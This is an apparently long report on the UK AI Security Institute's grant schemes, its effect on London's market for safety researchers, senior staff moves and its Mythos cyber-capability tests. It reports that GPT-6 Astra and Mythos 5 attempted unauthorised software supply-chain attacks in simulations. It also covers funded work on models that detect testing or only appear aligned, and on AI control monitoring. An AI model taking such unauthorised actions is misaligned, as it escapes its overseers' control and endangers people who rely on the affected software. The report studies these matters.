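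This scheme was designed to be quick. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants would hear within two to four weeks whether they were shortlisted. Shortlisted applicants would then spend about two weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor from the institute's staff, and get a decision within another four weeks. Some applicants still wanted a clearer and faster process, and after three months the institute announced changes in its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*.

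The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts. The Alignment Project had opened two days earlier. The institute does not appear to have published a list of winners, so outsiders know very little about what the fund achieved. The fund's £5 million could have paid for 25 grants of the largest size or 100 of the smallest.

### The Alignment Project

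The Alignment Project funds research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try. Its founding partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences and two British public funders. Amazon's contribution included £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

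Even the original £15 million was a lot of money for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such research, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year. The institute's fund was worth about $20 million, but was to be spent over more than one year. It was much smaller than Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

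Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with one of them for the length of the grant, so most doctoral students could join a team but not lead one. Some of the funders would invest in companies in return for shares instead of giving them a grant.

Applicants had six weeks to submit a short outline. Over 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101, and each of those teams worked with a research sponsor for three or four weeks on its plan and budget. A panel then judged the full proposals. The institute kept the sponsors off this panel so they could not argue for proposals they had helped write. Sixty teams won grants, about one in 13 applicants.

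The total grew from £15 million to £27 million in February 2026, when the institute announced the awards. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the extra £12 million, and the rest came from Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several charities and investors. The extra money arrived long after applications had closed, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* described the money's purpose as paying for more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. The average award was about £450,000, so £15 million would have covered roughly 33 projects, and the extra £12 million probably paid for most of the other 27.

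In the same month, the government promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that there would be a second round that summer, but it did not happen. By August, the AI Security Institute said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant schemes. It gave no reason.

### What the money buys

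The grants mostly pay for researchers' time. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, is using its grant to employ five people full time for two years to study whether AI models can detect when they are being tested. The AI Security Institute has its own staff on this problem, but few people work on it, so ten person-years of research is a large addition.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying how training works. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors, using a procedure called an optimiser to choose each step. Many different settings of those numbers can produce similarly low errors, and it is hard to predict which one today's optimisers will reach. Some settings might give a model that behaves as intended, and others a model that only appears to. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose results follow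 a known probability distribution, so researchers could in principle calculate how likely each kind of outcome is. The grant pays for tests at a larger scale and for experiments on whether the method can steer training towards the safer outcomes. The steering is the most speculative part, because researchers still have to work out which settings are safe.

A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system without goals of its own has less reason to deceive anybody. The system also tracks where on the web its information came from and how far to trust it.

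Winners can also get computing power and ongoing help from a research sponsor, typically through a monthly call. A university group that runs experiments on large models could not do much without the computing power, though a mathematician may hardly need it.

The grant terms in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) have drawbacks. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small non-profit has to cover salaries until the money arrives. Researchers own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on. Any limits on publication depend on the project and who is funding it.

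### How much goes to British researchers

All or nearly all of the Systemic grants went to teams led from the UK. Counting each project by the organisation named first, five of the 20 were in London: two at King's College London and one each at Imperial College, Queen Mary and the Alan Turing Institute. Another 14 were elsewhere in the UK, including three at Oxford and two at Edinburgh. The last went to Newton's Tree, a health technology company for which the institute gave no location. London's share was therefore 25 or 30 per cent, worth at most £1.2 million. Researchers in Canada and Australia took part in two projects led by British universities.

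The Alignment Project is much more international. The government said that the 60 projects came from eight countries but did not give the number in each. At least four are in the United States: the Stanford project on optimisers, two more at Stanford described in the university's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and one led by economists at Yale and MIT. Awards also went to LawZero in Canada and the ELLIS Institute in Germany. If Britain is one of the eight countries, the other four must have at least one project each, so at least ten of the 60 are abroad.

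The true number is probably much higher, because anyone could apply and a large part of the field works in the United States. As an illustration, if half of the £27 million went abroad, British teams would have received about £17.5 million of the two schemes' combined £31 million, or 56 per cent. That share depends heavily on the Alignment Project, because it is nearly seven times the size of the Systemic scheme's first phase.

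Spending British taxpayers' money on professors at Stanford can be justified partly because other funders share the cost. A way to make AI models safer is also about as useful wherever it is discovered, as long as the companies use it. The grants are a weaker way of building expertise in Britain, since a researcher in California will normally stay there after finishing a project.

### Whether grants are worth the staff time

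Grants can reach people whom the institute has almost no chance of hiring. To join, a professor with a permanent post would have to leave her students, perhaps move to another country, and accept a salary of no more than £145,000. With a grant, she can keep her job and spend part of her time on alignment, and she doesn't need a visa.

In August 2025, Irving told users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, that a core theme of the fund was to bring more experts in theory and software verification into safety research, including people who had never worked on it (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He also invited them to apply for places at a conference in London that October.

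Irving was especially keen on complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems require. One of their old questions is how somebody with little computing power can check the claims of somebody with far more. People overseeing an AI system more capable than themselves face much the same problem. Irving's own method, debate, is an attempt to solve it.

The Yale and MIT project draws on another discipline. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues study how rules and information affect people's incentives, and they are applying this work to AI. They are examining, among other things, what an AI system should remember. A developer can make a system forget something completely, which an employer cannot do with an employee, and this may offer new ways to influence the system's behaviour.

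Grants of £27 million could also pay for about 105 researchers for two years, roughly as many people as the institute's whole technical staff. This assumes that each costs about £128,000 a year, including pension contributions, as a researcher in the middle of Level 5 on the institute's pay scale does. University overheads and computing would reduce the number, although many academic researchers earn less than this.

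The grants take time from the institute's own researchers, who had to read the applications and now have to follow the projects. If they spent half an hour on each of the 800 applications, six hours on each of the 101 shortlisted proposals, and an hour a month for two years on each of the 60 projects, the total would be about 2,450 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. Even if the true figure is three times as high, that seems a reasonable amount of time to spend directing £27 million of research. But the work falls mainly on the alignment and control teams, and the people best able to judge a proposal are also the ones whose own research the institute most needs to keep going without interruption.

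Relying on those teams may also narrow the research. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute's staff admitted that their list of research questions was most detailed on subjects that they or their collaborators already worked on, such as debate. They said this did not reflect what they thought most important, and invited proposals on other subjects. The awards to economists and physicists suggest that the institute was willing to fund such proposals.

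It is too early to judge the quality of the research. Alignment projects can last two years, so many will not finish until 2028. The Systemic grants were for 12 months and most should have ended by mid-2026, but the institute does not appear to have published an assessment of them.

### Money from companies whose models the institute tests

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. Anthropic has supported it from the start, and Microsoft joined in 2026. The institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The institute is meant to be independent of the companies, so it is awkward that they help pay for one of its main programmes.

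The institute might go easier on a company that gives it money, but the size and use of OpenAI's £5.6 million make this less likely. The money is equal to about 8 per cent of the institute's annual funding, and it pays outside researchers, not the staff who test OpenAI's models. Losing early access to the companies' models would also hurt the institute far more than losing a grant.

The institute has also continued to publish results unfavourable to the companies. In September 2026, seven months after OpenAI's grant, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted the same kind of attack during one of the institute's tests. This is good evidence that the money has not stopped the institute from publishing such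 results, though nobody outside can check the findings it keeps private.

A company might also use its money to influence which research gets done. OpenAI said that its grant did not affect the selection process, which is believable because the experts had already reviewed the proposals. It is less clear whether the earlier partners influenced selection. The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* that each funder could score proposals by its own criteria. That would have allowed Anthropic to favour research useful to its own products or mark down a project likely to embarrass it, though there is no evidence that it did either.

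The advisory board raises similar questions. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, advises the Alignment Project and also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer pointed out when the fund opened. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. A third, Bengio, founded LawZero, which won a grant. The advisers guide the fund's direction, which is different from choosing the winners, and the institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment. Excluding everyone with such connections would have ruled out many of the best candidates, as it would have among the Taskforce's first recruits. The institute could still publish which funders scored which proposals, and whether Bengio stayed out of the decision on LawZero.

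## Effects on the London market for safety researchers

The institute hired more than 100 technical staff, but the number of safety researchers in London may have grown by less. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in the city, also employed people to study the risks of AI, as did London universities, charities and small testing firms. Some of the institute's recruits would have worked for one of them anyway.

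### Additions and transfers

An addition is a recruit who would not otherwise be doing safety research in London. Most additions come from abroad or other fields, but some are London safety researchers who would otherwise have left the city or the field. A transfer is a recruit who would otherwise have worked for another London safety employer.

A recruit's previous job is only a rough guide to whether the institute has added a researcher to the London market or taken one from another employer there. An American who moves to London to join the institute is a transfer if she would otherwise have accepted an offer from Google DeepMind's London office, even if she has never worked in Britain.

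The numbers in this table are invented. They show how the accounting would work if the institute hired exactly 100 researchers.

| Where the recruits came from | Hired | Would otherwise have worked in London AI safety | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Other fields | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| London safety researchers about to leave | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other London safety employers | 35 | 35 | 0 |
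| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In this example, 65 of the institute's 100 recruits appear to add to London's supply of safety researchers, but 15 of them would have joined another London employer, so only 50 are additions. The other 50 leave London's other employers 50 people short. If those employers eventually replace 20 of them with people from abroad or from other fields, they have 30 fewer researchers than they would have had, and London has 70 more in total.

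How many researchers other employers can replace depends on whether London was short of money or of qualified people. If many qualified people wanted safety jobs but there was too little money to employ them, each new government post would let one more person into the field. If qualified people were scarce, the institute would mostly be taking researchers whom other employers could not replace.

The market probably had a shortage of experienced safety researchers and, at more junior levels, more willing people than funding. The institute's alignment grants drew more than 800 applications, which suggests that many people wanted to do this work and lacked the funding. But Hogarth called hiring the hardest problem the Taskforce had faced, and he was looking mainly for people with years of experience.

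### Where the staff came from

The AI Security Institute says its technical staff come from company, university and nonprofit laboratories, but gives no breakdown. The backgrounds of its leaders are easier to establish, and the table covers eight people who have held senior posts there.

| Previous work | Senior people |
|---|---|
| AI companies | Jade Leung (OpenAI), Geoffrey Irving (Google DeepMind) |
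| Universities | Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal (both Oxford) |
| Intelligence agencies | Adam Beaumont (GCHQ) |
| Civil service | Nate Burnikell |
| Technology business and investment | Ian Hogarth, Henry de Zoete |

De Zoete could also go in the civil service row. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), he had long advised the government on AI and had founded the start-up Look After My Bills.

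Irving moved between jobs in London. Leung is harder to classify because she came from OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, and it is unclear where she would have worked if she had stayed. Summerfield and Gal came from Oxford, so whatever time they gave the institute was a gain for London but not for Britain. Gal kept his university post. Summerfield was a neuroscientist, so the institute was partly bringing in knowledge from another field. None of the eight came from a London safety charity.

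The less senior staff are more varied. Xander Davies, the young American on the misuse red team, is the clearest example of a recruit from abroad, because he chose London over a job in San Francisco. Asa Cooper Stickland had been a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, according to *Asa Cooper Stickland*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. His doctorate was from Edinburgh, so he may have been returning to Britain.

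Other recruits had studied in London. Alexandra Souly, a red-team researcher, studied machine learning at University College London (UCL) and had been a software engineer at Microsoft, according to MATS's *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*. She had also interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group in California, so she might well have entered the field without the institute. The acting head of the team that stress-tests models' alignment finished his doctorate at UCL in January 2025, according to MATS.

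Alex Remedios is probably the best example of someone who entered AI safety from another field, because nothing in his earlier career in ordinary software engineering pointed towards it. According to his website, he had run a small consultancy that built computing systems for machine-learning teams, and before that he had worked for Amazon and a video games studio.

Of these five technical staff, two came from the United States, two had studied at UCL and one came from general software work. The 40 per cent who came from the United States cannot be generalised to all the institute's researchers, partly because five is a small number.

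People with public profiles differ from the rest of the staff. Three of the five appear on the website of a training programme, where researchers describe themselves to attract students. Staff who do classified work have good reason not to publish a profile. A profile may also list a famous university or company but omit six months at a small London charity, which is the kind of job that would reveal a transfer.

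Lists of current staff also exaggerate how long people stay. If an employer hires ten people a year who stay for one year and another ten who stay for four, its staff list will eventually show about ten short-stayers and 40 long-stayers at any time, although it hires equal numbers of both.

### Where they went

London gained little when Irving joined the institute in 2024, because he already worked for another London employer. It lost a senior researcher in 2026, when he left to start a nonprofit for alignment research and move back to the San Francisco area. But he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving for family reasons, so he would presumably have left London whoever employed him. He said he would continue to advise the institute and offered to help persuade senior candidates to join it.

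At the end of September 2026, Leung gave up her full-time jobs as chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office attributed this to personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University.

Brigit Goebelbecker worked on the institute's strategy for two years before the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on co-operation between AI systems and people, named her its chief executive from October 2026. She had earlier worked on road safety in East Africa and helped to launch a cybersecurity programme worth over $100 million in New York, according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026). The institute seems to have recruited her from other fields and then lost her to a charity, which is the opposite of the worry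 that it takes staff from nonprofits.

Peter Wallich, the former adviser who criticised standard civil service hiring, also moved to a nonprofit, the Constellation Institute in the United States. GovInsider reports that he is relaunching its Astra Fellowship, which trains safety researchers and helps employers find them. He mentors researchers in both the UK and the United States.

Three of these four people now work at least partly for an American organisation or in America. None of them joined an AI company. Of those who left earlier, Krueger returned to academic work and Chowdhury to her own projects.

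Rajkumar's departure in 2024 may not have been voluntary. Coulter reported for Reuters that August that, according to three sources close to DSIT, Peter Kyle had sacked Rajkumar as a policy adviser in July, soon after Labour came to power. Rajkumar announced he was leaving but did not say anyone had ended his contract. New ministers often bring in their own advisers, so his removal need not have been a judgement on the institute.

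The lack of moves to AI companies in this group is weak evidence that such moves are rare. Charities issue press releases when they appoint chief executives, but companies usually don't announce that they have hired an engineer. Companies are most likely to make offers to the researchers who test their models, and few of those researchers have a public profile.

Staff can also work with a company without leaving the institute. Remedios spends part of his time on Anthropic's fellowship programme, studying how to control Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the rest at the institute, evaluating frontier models. He may bring back useful knowledge of how a company's safeguards work, but the arrangement is a little awkward because the institute tests Anthropic's models. It could also help Anthropic assess someone it might want to hire.

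Matt Clifford, who was not on the institute's staff, made a better-known move when he took a job with Anthropic and resigned as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He had organised the Bletchley Park summit and advised two governments on AI. In The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the campaigner Tom Brake objected that people who take detailed knowledge of policy to a company can weaken the government's position later. The same concern would apply to a researcher who left the institute for a company knowing which weaknesses the institute had found in a competitor's model.

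### Competition for the same people

The institute's recruitment is a greater risk to small charities than to large companies. Google DeepMind can lose two safety researchers with little disruption, but a charity with 12 researchers would lose a sixth of its research staff and perhaps the only person who understands one of its projects.

A researcher at a London charity could get a pay rise and early access to models by joining the institute, whereas a researcher at Google DeepMind would probably have to take a large pay cut.

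Established academics such as Summerfield and Gal can combine a government role with a university post, but doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers more often have to choose between the two. A university that loses a promising young researcher may not notice the full effect until years later, when it needs somebody to supervise the next group of students.

New researchers have been entering the field fairly quickly, which should ease competition for junior staff. MATS, a 12-week training programme with offices in Berkeley and London, had trained more than 450 people in three and a half years, or about 129 a year, according to *Apply to MATS 9.0*. The institute's technical team grew by about 36 people a year between May 2024 and spring 2026. MATS alone therefore trained people more than three times as fast as the institute added them, although many of its trainees were in the United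 States.

The programme reports that 80 per cent of the trainees who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It lists the institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research as their employers. The London employers on that list recruit from the same group of people, so the institute often hires trainees whom Apollo or Google DeepMind could have hired.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that also trains people for policy work, expanded in London while the institute was growing. Its *Annual Report 2025* reports a record 74 people on its three-month fellowships that year, with groups in both London and Washington for the first time, and a new London office. Some of GovAI's former fellows went to the institute. This expansion is evidence against the idea that the institute was leaving London's other organisations unable to find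 people, though GovAI might have grown even faster without it.

Anthropic has probably increased competition for senior staff more than any charity has. The Next Web describes it as expanding quickly in Britain, including through a $45 billion deal for computing power with the British company Nscale. If Anthropic hires many safety researchers in London, other employers will find it harder to keep theirs, and that effect will be difficult to separate from the institute's.

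### Work for London's testing firms

The institute can also create jobs by paying other organisations to do research. Several of the Taskforce's early partners were British, including Apollo Research and the AI company Faculty. If Apollo wins a contract and hires someone from abroad to do the work, London gains a researcher who isn't on the institute's staff list. If Apollo assigns one of its existing researchers instead, the contract only makes the firm's income more secure.

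A £1 million contract would pay for just under eight years of one researcher's work before overheads, at the cost of £128,000 a year assumed earlier for someone in the middle of the institute's pay scale. Contractors can also set their own salaries, so the government can use contracts to get help from people who would not accept civil service pay.

The institute did not create this group of firms on its own. Apollo was already working with the Taskforce by the end of October 2023, before the institute existed, and its founders included former MATS trainees. Other early partners, such as RAND and Redwood Research, were American, so their work for the Taskforce would mostly have supported jobs outside Britain.

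Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the ecosystem that grew up around the institute and the Bletchley Park summit has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Those figures are much too large for safety research alone, since probably only a little over 1,000 people worldwide were working on AI safety full time in 2025. They make more sense as figures for the whole British AI assurance industry, which includes firms that check whether ordinary business software is accurate, fair or legally compliant. Many of those jobs would surely exist even if the government had never tested a frontier model.

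The two writers are more persuasive when they suggest that the institute help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure such as power and water. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. Certified firms would find it easier to win work from private customers too, so the institute could increase demand for London's testers without paying for all of it. This would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

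The institute may also take some work away from these firms. It tests frontier models as a public service, and a company that gets a thorough government test may feel less need to pay for a private one. The effect is probably small as long as the institute concentrates on weapons, hacking and loss of control, where private firms often lack the necessary knowledge.

### Inspect as a shared skill

The institute released Inspect, its free toolkit for testing AI models, in May 2024. A test written in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a way to score the results. Engineers can change one part without rewriting the rest, for example by running the same hacking tasks on a new model, or by giving the old model better tools to see whether its score improves.

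Shared software makes an engineer's experience more useful in other jobs. If each employer had its own testing system, a new engineer might spend weeks learning it, and much of that knowledge would be useless in the next job. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use Inspect, so an engineer who has used it for two years at the institute can start work at any of them sooner.

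Inspect helps small organisations in particular. A charity with three engineers would struggle to build and maintain its own testing software, but with Inspect it can spend the time on the tests themselves. It can also look for recruits who already know the software. These portable skills also make it easier for the institute to lose staff, because other employers can hire engineers who became expert in Inspect at the institute's expense. A government that wants better testing everywhere has less reason to regret this than a private company might.

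The benefit to London is less clear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that British firms could gain an advantage from a pool of people trained on Inspect and from being able to work with the team that improves it. The second argument is stronger, because a London firm can easily meet that team to discuss a missing feature. But people in Berkeley or Singapore can download Inspect and learn it just as well, so it probably adds more to the world's supply of capable testers than to London's.

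### A reason to live in London

Before 2023, people who wanted to do technical safety research in London depended heavily on Google DeepMind for jobs. The institute became another large employer, and it does not develop frontier models. This matters to people who are uneasy about helping a company build technology that worries them, as Irving was.

A second large employer also makes moving to London less risky. A researcher can leave California for a 24-month contract with more confidence if she expects to find work afterwards at Google DeepMind, Apollo, a university or a charity. She may decide not to go if the only other safety jobs are in California. Each London employer therefore makes the others' jobs a little more attractive, even when they compete for the same person.

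The institute's ability to sponsor visas also helps it recruit, since a small charity may find that difficult or expensive. According to its *Careers* page, staff can work from government offices in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh or Salford. Some people in its staff totals may therefore live far from London, though researchers who want to meet others in the field have a reason to choose London.

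### The San Francisco office

The institute at first planned to recruit in California as well. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, due to open that summer, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It wanted the office so that it could hire more top talent, work closely with its American counterpart and meet more of the AI research community, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office*. Hogarth wrote in his progress report that month that people would "soon be able to work for the UK AI Safety Institute in Silicon Valley".

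Sunak's government lost the general election that July. In August, Coulter reported, citing one source close to DSIT, that the new government was considering scrapping the office to save money. The plan had been to pay local market rates, estimated at upwards of $100,000 a person. That figure was about £76,000 at the article's exchange rate, within the range the institute pays in London. Salaries near that level would not have drawn many researchers away from OpenAI or Anthropic, although "upwards of" may have included much higher ones.

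*The UK's AI Policy Pivot*, from the Washington think tank the American Enterprise Institute, went further and stated that Labour would no longer contribute significantly to the office. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the article covers the same cuts and sacking as the Reuters report and may have treated a possibility as a decision.

The government does not appear to have announced what happened to the plan. In October 2026 the vacancies on the institute's job board were in London, and in November its careers page listed only British offices. The office most likely never opened, or at least never became a regular workplace.

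An office in San Francisco would have helped the institute but could have reduced the number of people who moved to London. Somebody like Davies might have been able to join the British government without moving. Without one, though, the institute could not employ good candidates who would not leave California or keep staff who had to return there. Irving wanted to start his own organisation, so an office might not have kept him, but it would have given him another choice.

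### The case that the institute draws people in

The best evidence for this view is that the institute hired people like Davies and Remedios, who were not previously working in AI safety in London. The institute also has more than 100 technical posts that do not depend on charitable donations. Because the field has more keen junior researchers than jobs, adding many posts should allow more people to stay in it.

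The institute's staff also help train people it may never employ. The red team has its own group of trainees at MATS, and Cooper Stickland has mentored researchers for that programme and two others. If some of those trainees join London charities, they will partly make up for the researchers those charities lose to the institute.

These examples show that the institute has brought people in, but they are too few and too unrepresentative to show how many. GovAI might have grown, and MATS might have come to London, because of Google DeepMind or the city's universities, or because charitable donors had more money to spend on AI safety, rather than because of the institute.

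The institute cannot have directly added more researchers than it has hired, and at least some of those hires, including Irving, were transfers. It seems reasonable to guess that a few dozen of the current technical staff are additions. That would be a small change in London's labour market as a whole but a large one in AI safety. The institute could considerably reduce the uncertainty, without naming anybody, by publishing an annual table showing how many technical staff had joined from each type of employer and country, and where the leavers had gone.

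### The case that it drains others or trains staff for the companies

The opposing case is strongest for experienced researchers. A charity can replace a junior researcher from the latest group of trainees, but it may search for a year to replace somebody who can run a research programme. The institute wants those people too and can usually pay them more. An increase in the total number of researchers in London does little to help a charity that has lost its best one.

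None of the recruits described here is a clear example of someone leaving a small charity for the government. But small charities rarely announce such departures, so a moderate number could easily have gone unnoticed. The difference in pay shows why people might leave the charities, but not how many have.

The argument that the institute trains people for AI companies also rests more on researchers' motives for moving than on known cases. Its researchers learn how several companies' safeguards fail, which few other employers can teach them. Many are on two-year contracts, and the companies can offer several times their salaries. Those who told The Star that their time there was a "tour of duty" presumably expect to leave. It would be surprising if none of the institute's researchers went to the companies.

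If a researcher leaves the institute for a safety team at Google DeepMind's headquarters, the number of safety researchers in London stays the same. The number falls if the researcher moves to San Francisco, or if DeepMind assigns them to work on making its models more capable.

The public may still lose something when the total number of safety researchers stays the same, because the institute and the companies do different research. Irving argues that safety work inside companies covers a fairly narrow range of approaches, and that independent organisations might find the ones that work. When the institute began to study AI control, no developer was using control defences, so its staff had to invent them, with one team playing the defender and another the attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. A researcher who leaves the institute for either company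 today could help improve defences that are in use, but would be less free to work on problems the company does not yet think it has.

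## What changed in Whitehall's technical knowledge

More safety researchers in London do not by themselves make the government better informed about AI. A ministry can ignore the experts it employs, or take their advice without anyone senior noticing when a claim is wrong. Outsiders can't measure a government's knowledge directly, but they can examine who holds the senior posts, whether those people could judge a technical claim, whether a particular piece of advice informed a decision, and how much skill exists outside the institute.

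### Who holds the senior posts

Officials can judge technical claims without being able to train a model. They need to know, for example, that a high score on a hacking test may be weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended company, and they need someone to ask when they aren't sure.

By that standard, the biggest change came in August 2025, when two of the institute's leaders moved into more senior government posts. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, replaced Matt Clifford as Keir Starmer's AI adviser. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she answered directly to Starmer and the Technology Secretary and split her time between No. 10 and the institute. Ollie Ilott, the founding director, became DSIT's interim director general for AI. The UK government's *Ollie Ilott* lists his responsibilities as the institute and "AI opportunities",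 the economic side of AI.

| Person | Earlier work | Posts since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ollie Ilott | Think-tank researcher, then civil servant | Interim director general for AI at DSIT |
| Jade Leung | AI governance at OpenAI | Prime Minister's AI adviser until September 2026, then vice-chair of the institute |
| Adam Beaumont | Chief AI officer at GCHQ | Interim director of the institute until August 2026, then back to GCHQ |
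| Henry de Zoete | Political adviser and technology entrepreneur | Director of the institute from August 2026 |
| Nate Burnikell | Civil servant | Chief strategy officer of the institute from August 2026 |

Leung and Ilott had each spent about two years working with people who test models, though neither was a machine-learning researcher. For someone who has to weigh expert advice, that experience is probably second only to having done the research. As Starmer's adviser, Leung could also find out from her own colleagues what an unreleased model had just done in a test.

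Advising the Prime Minister took some of Leung's time away from the institute, and her advice covered much more than safety. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) stressed the benefits of AI. The Cabinet Office reported that when she stepped down, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres.

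Beaumont, who replaced Ilott at the institute, had the strongest technical background of its three directors. The UK government's *Adam Beaumont* states that he had led an AI research lab and served as GCHQ's chief AI officer. Transformer expected him to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. The institute lost him when he returned to GCHQ after about a year, but the state kept his knowledge. GCHQ now has a senior official who has seen first-hand how the institute tests models.

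His successor, De Zoete, has a very different background. He advised Michael Gove when Gove was education secretary, ran the digital side of the Vote Leave campaign and was Sunak's top AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, as Trendall (2026) reports in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. He returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. DSIT said the appointment followed the recruitment rules, but did not tell Trendall whether it had advertised the post or considered anyone else.

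UKTN reported that Burnikell joined the institute in August 2026, but he had worked there since it was the Taskforce. He is an example of a career official who learned the subject on the job, and he has outlasted almost all the well-known researchers.

The institute's leadership has become less technical. In June the institute was looking for a chief research officer, but the August appointments that UKTN reported did not include one. By November its chief scientist, chief technology officer and one of its research directors had left those posts. De Zoete and Burnikell can still draw on more than 100 technical staff, so the institute has lost little of its ability to test models. But fewer of the people who speak to ministers may now be able to spot a flaw in a test themselves.

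The posts outside the institute are also insecure. When the Cabinet Office announced Leung's departure, it promised a new adviser "in due course". Earlier, in February 2026, DSIT had advertised Ilott's job as a permanent post at up to £174,000 (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). It wanted someone with "deep technical curiosity" and "the ability to empower experts", which are probably the right qualities for the post. Five months after the advertisement, the government announced that it would abolish the department.

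### From the Mythos test to the ministers' letter

The institute's work on Anthropic's Mythos model left a public record, which advice rarely does. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the institute published its findings on 13 April, and two ministers cited them in a letter to business leaders on 15 April.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude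 Opus 4.6.

Mythos succeeded in three of only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of an improvement, because it also counts the progress Mythos made in attempts that failed, some of which got most of the way.

The institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The staff therefore concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but they could not be sure about well-defended ones. The tests may also have understated its ability, because the staff limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit.

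Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the equipment that runs industrial sites. It got stuck in the office network before reaching that equipment, so institute staff warned that the failure did not show it was bad at industrial attacks. A newer version later passed every simulation the institute had, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

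*That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, attributes the institute's advantage to early access and to its having run the same tests since 2023, which let it compare Mythos with older models. This is only partly right, because the institute kept adding harder tests as models improved. Its published comparison on the two hardest levels of capture-the-flag task starts with models from August 2025. But the staff had the tests, software and earlier results ready when Mythos arrived, and could not have built all of that in six days.

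Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told businesses in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk regularly. They asked firms to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme for basic security, follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice, and sign up for its free warnings of possible attacks.

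The letter left out the institute's caveat about undefended networks. The omission hardly matters for a small firm with old software and weak passwords, because the finding applies to such firms. But the board of a large bank might have wanted to know that the institute had not tested Mythos against defences like the bank's.

Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that, by the institute's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The Decoder reported the institute's estimates as eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, but these were for hacking ability only. Doubling every eight months means 2.8-fold growth in a year, compared with 5.9-fold for every 4.7 months and eightfold for every four months.

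The ministers may have had a newer figure, since the institute found that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" its February trend. But it was unclear whether this was a faster trend or a single jump, and the letter did not mention that uncertainty. Someone in the department with experience with such estimates might have added a brief caveat.

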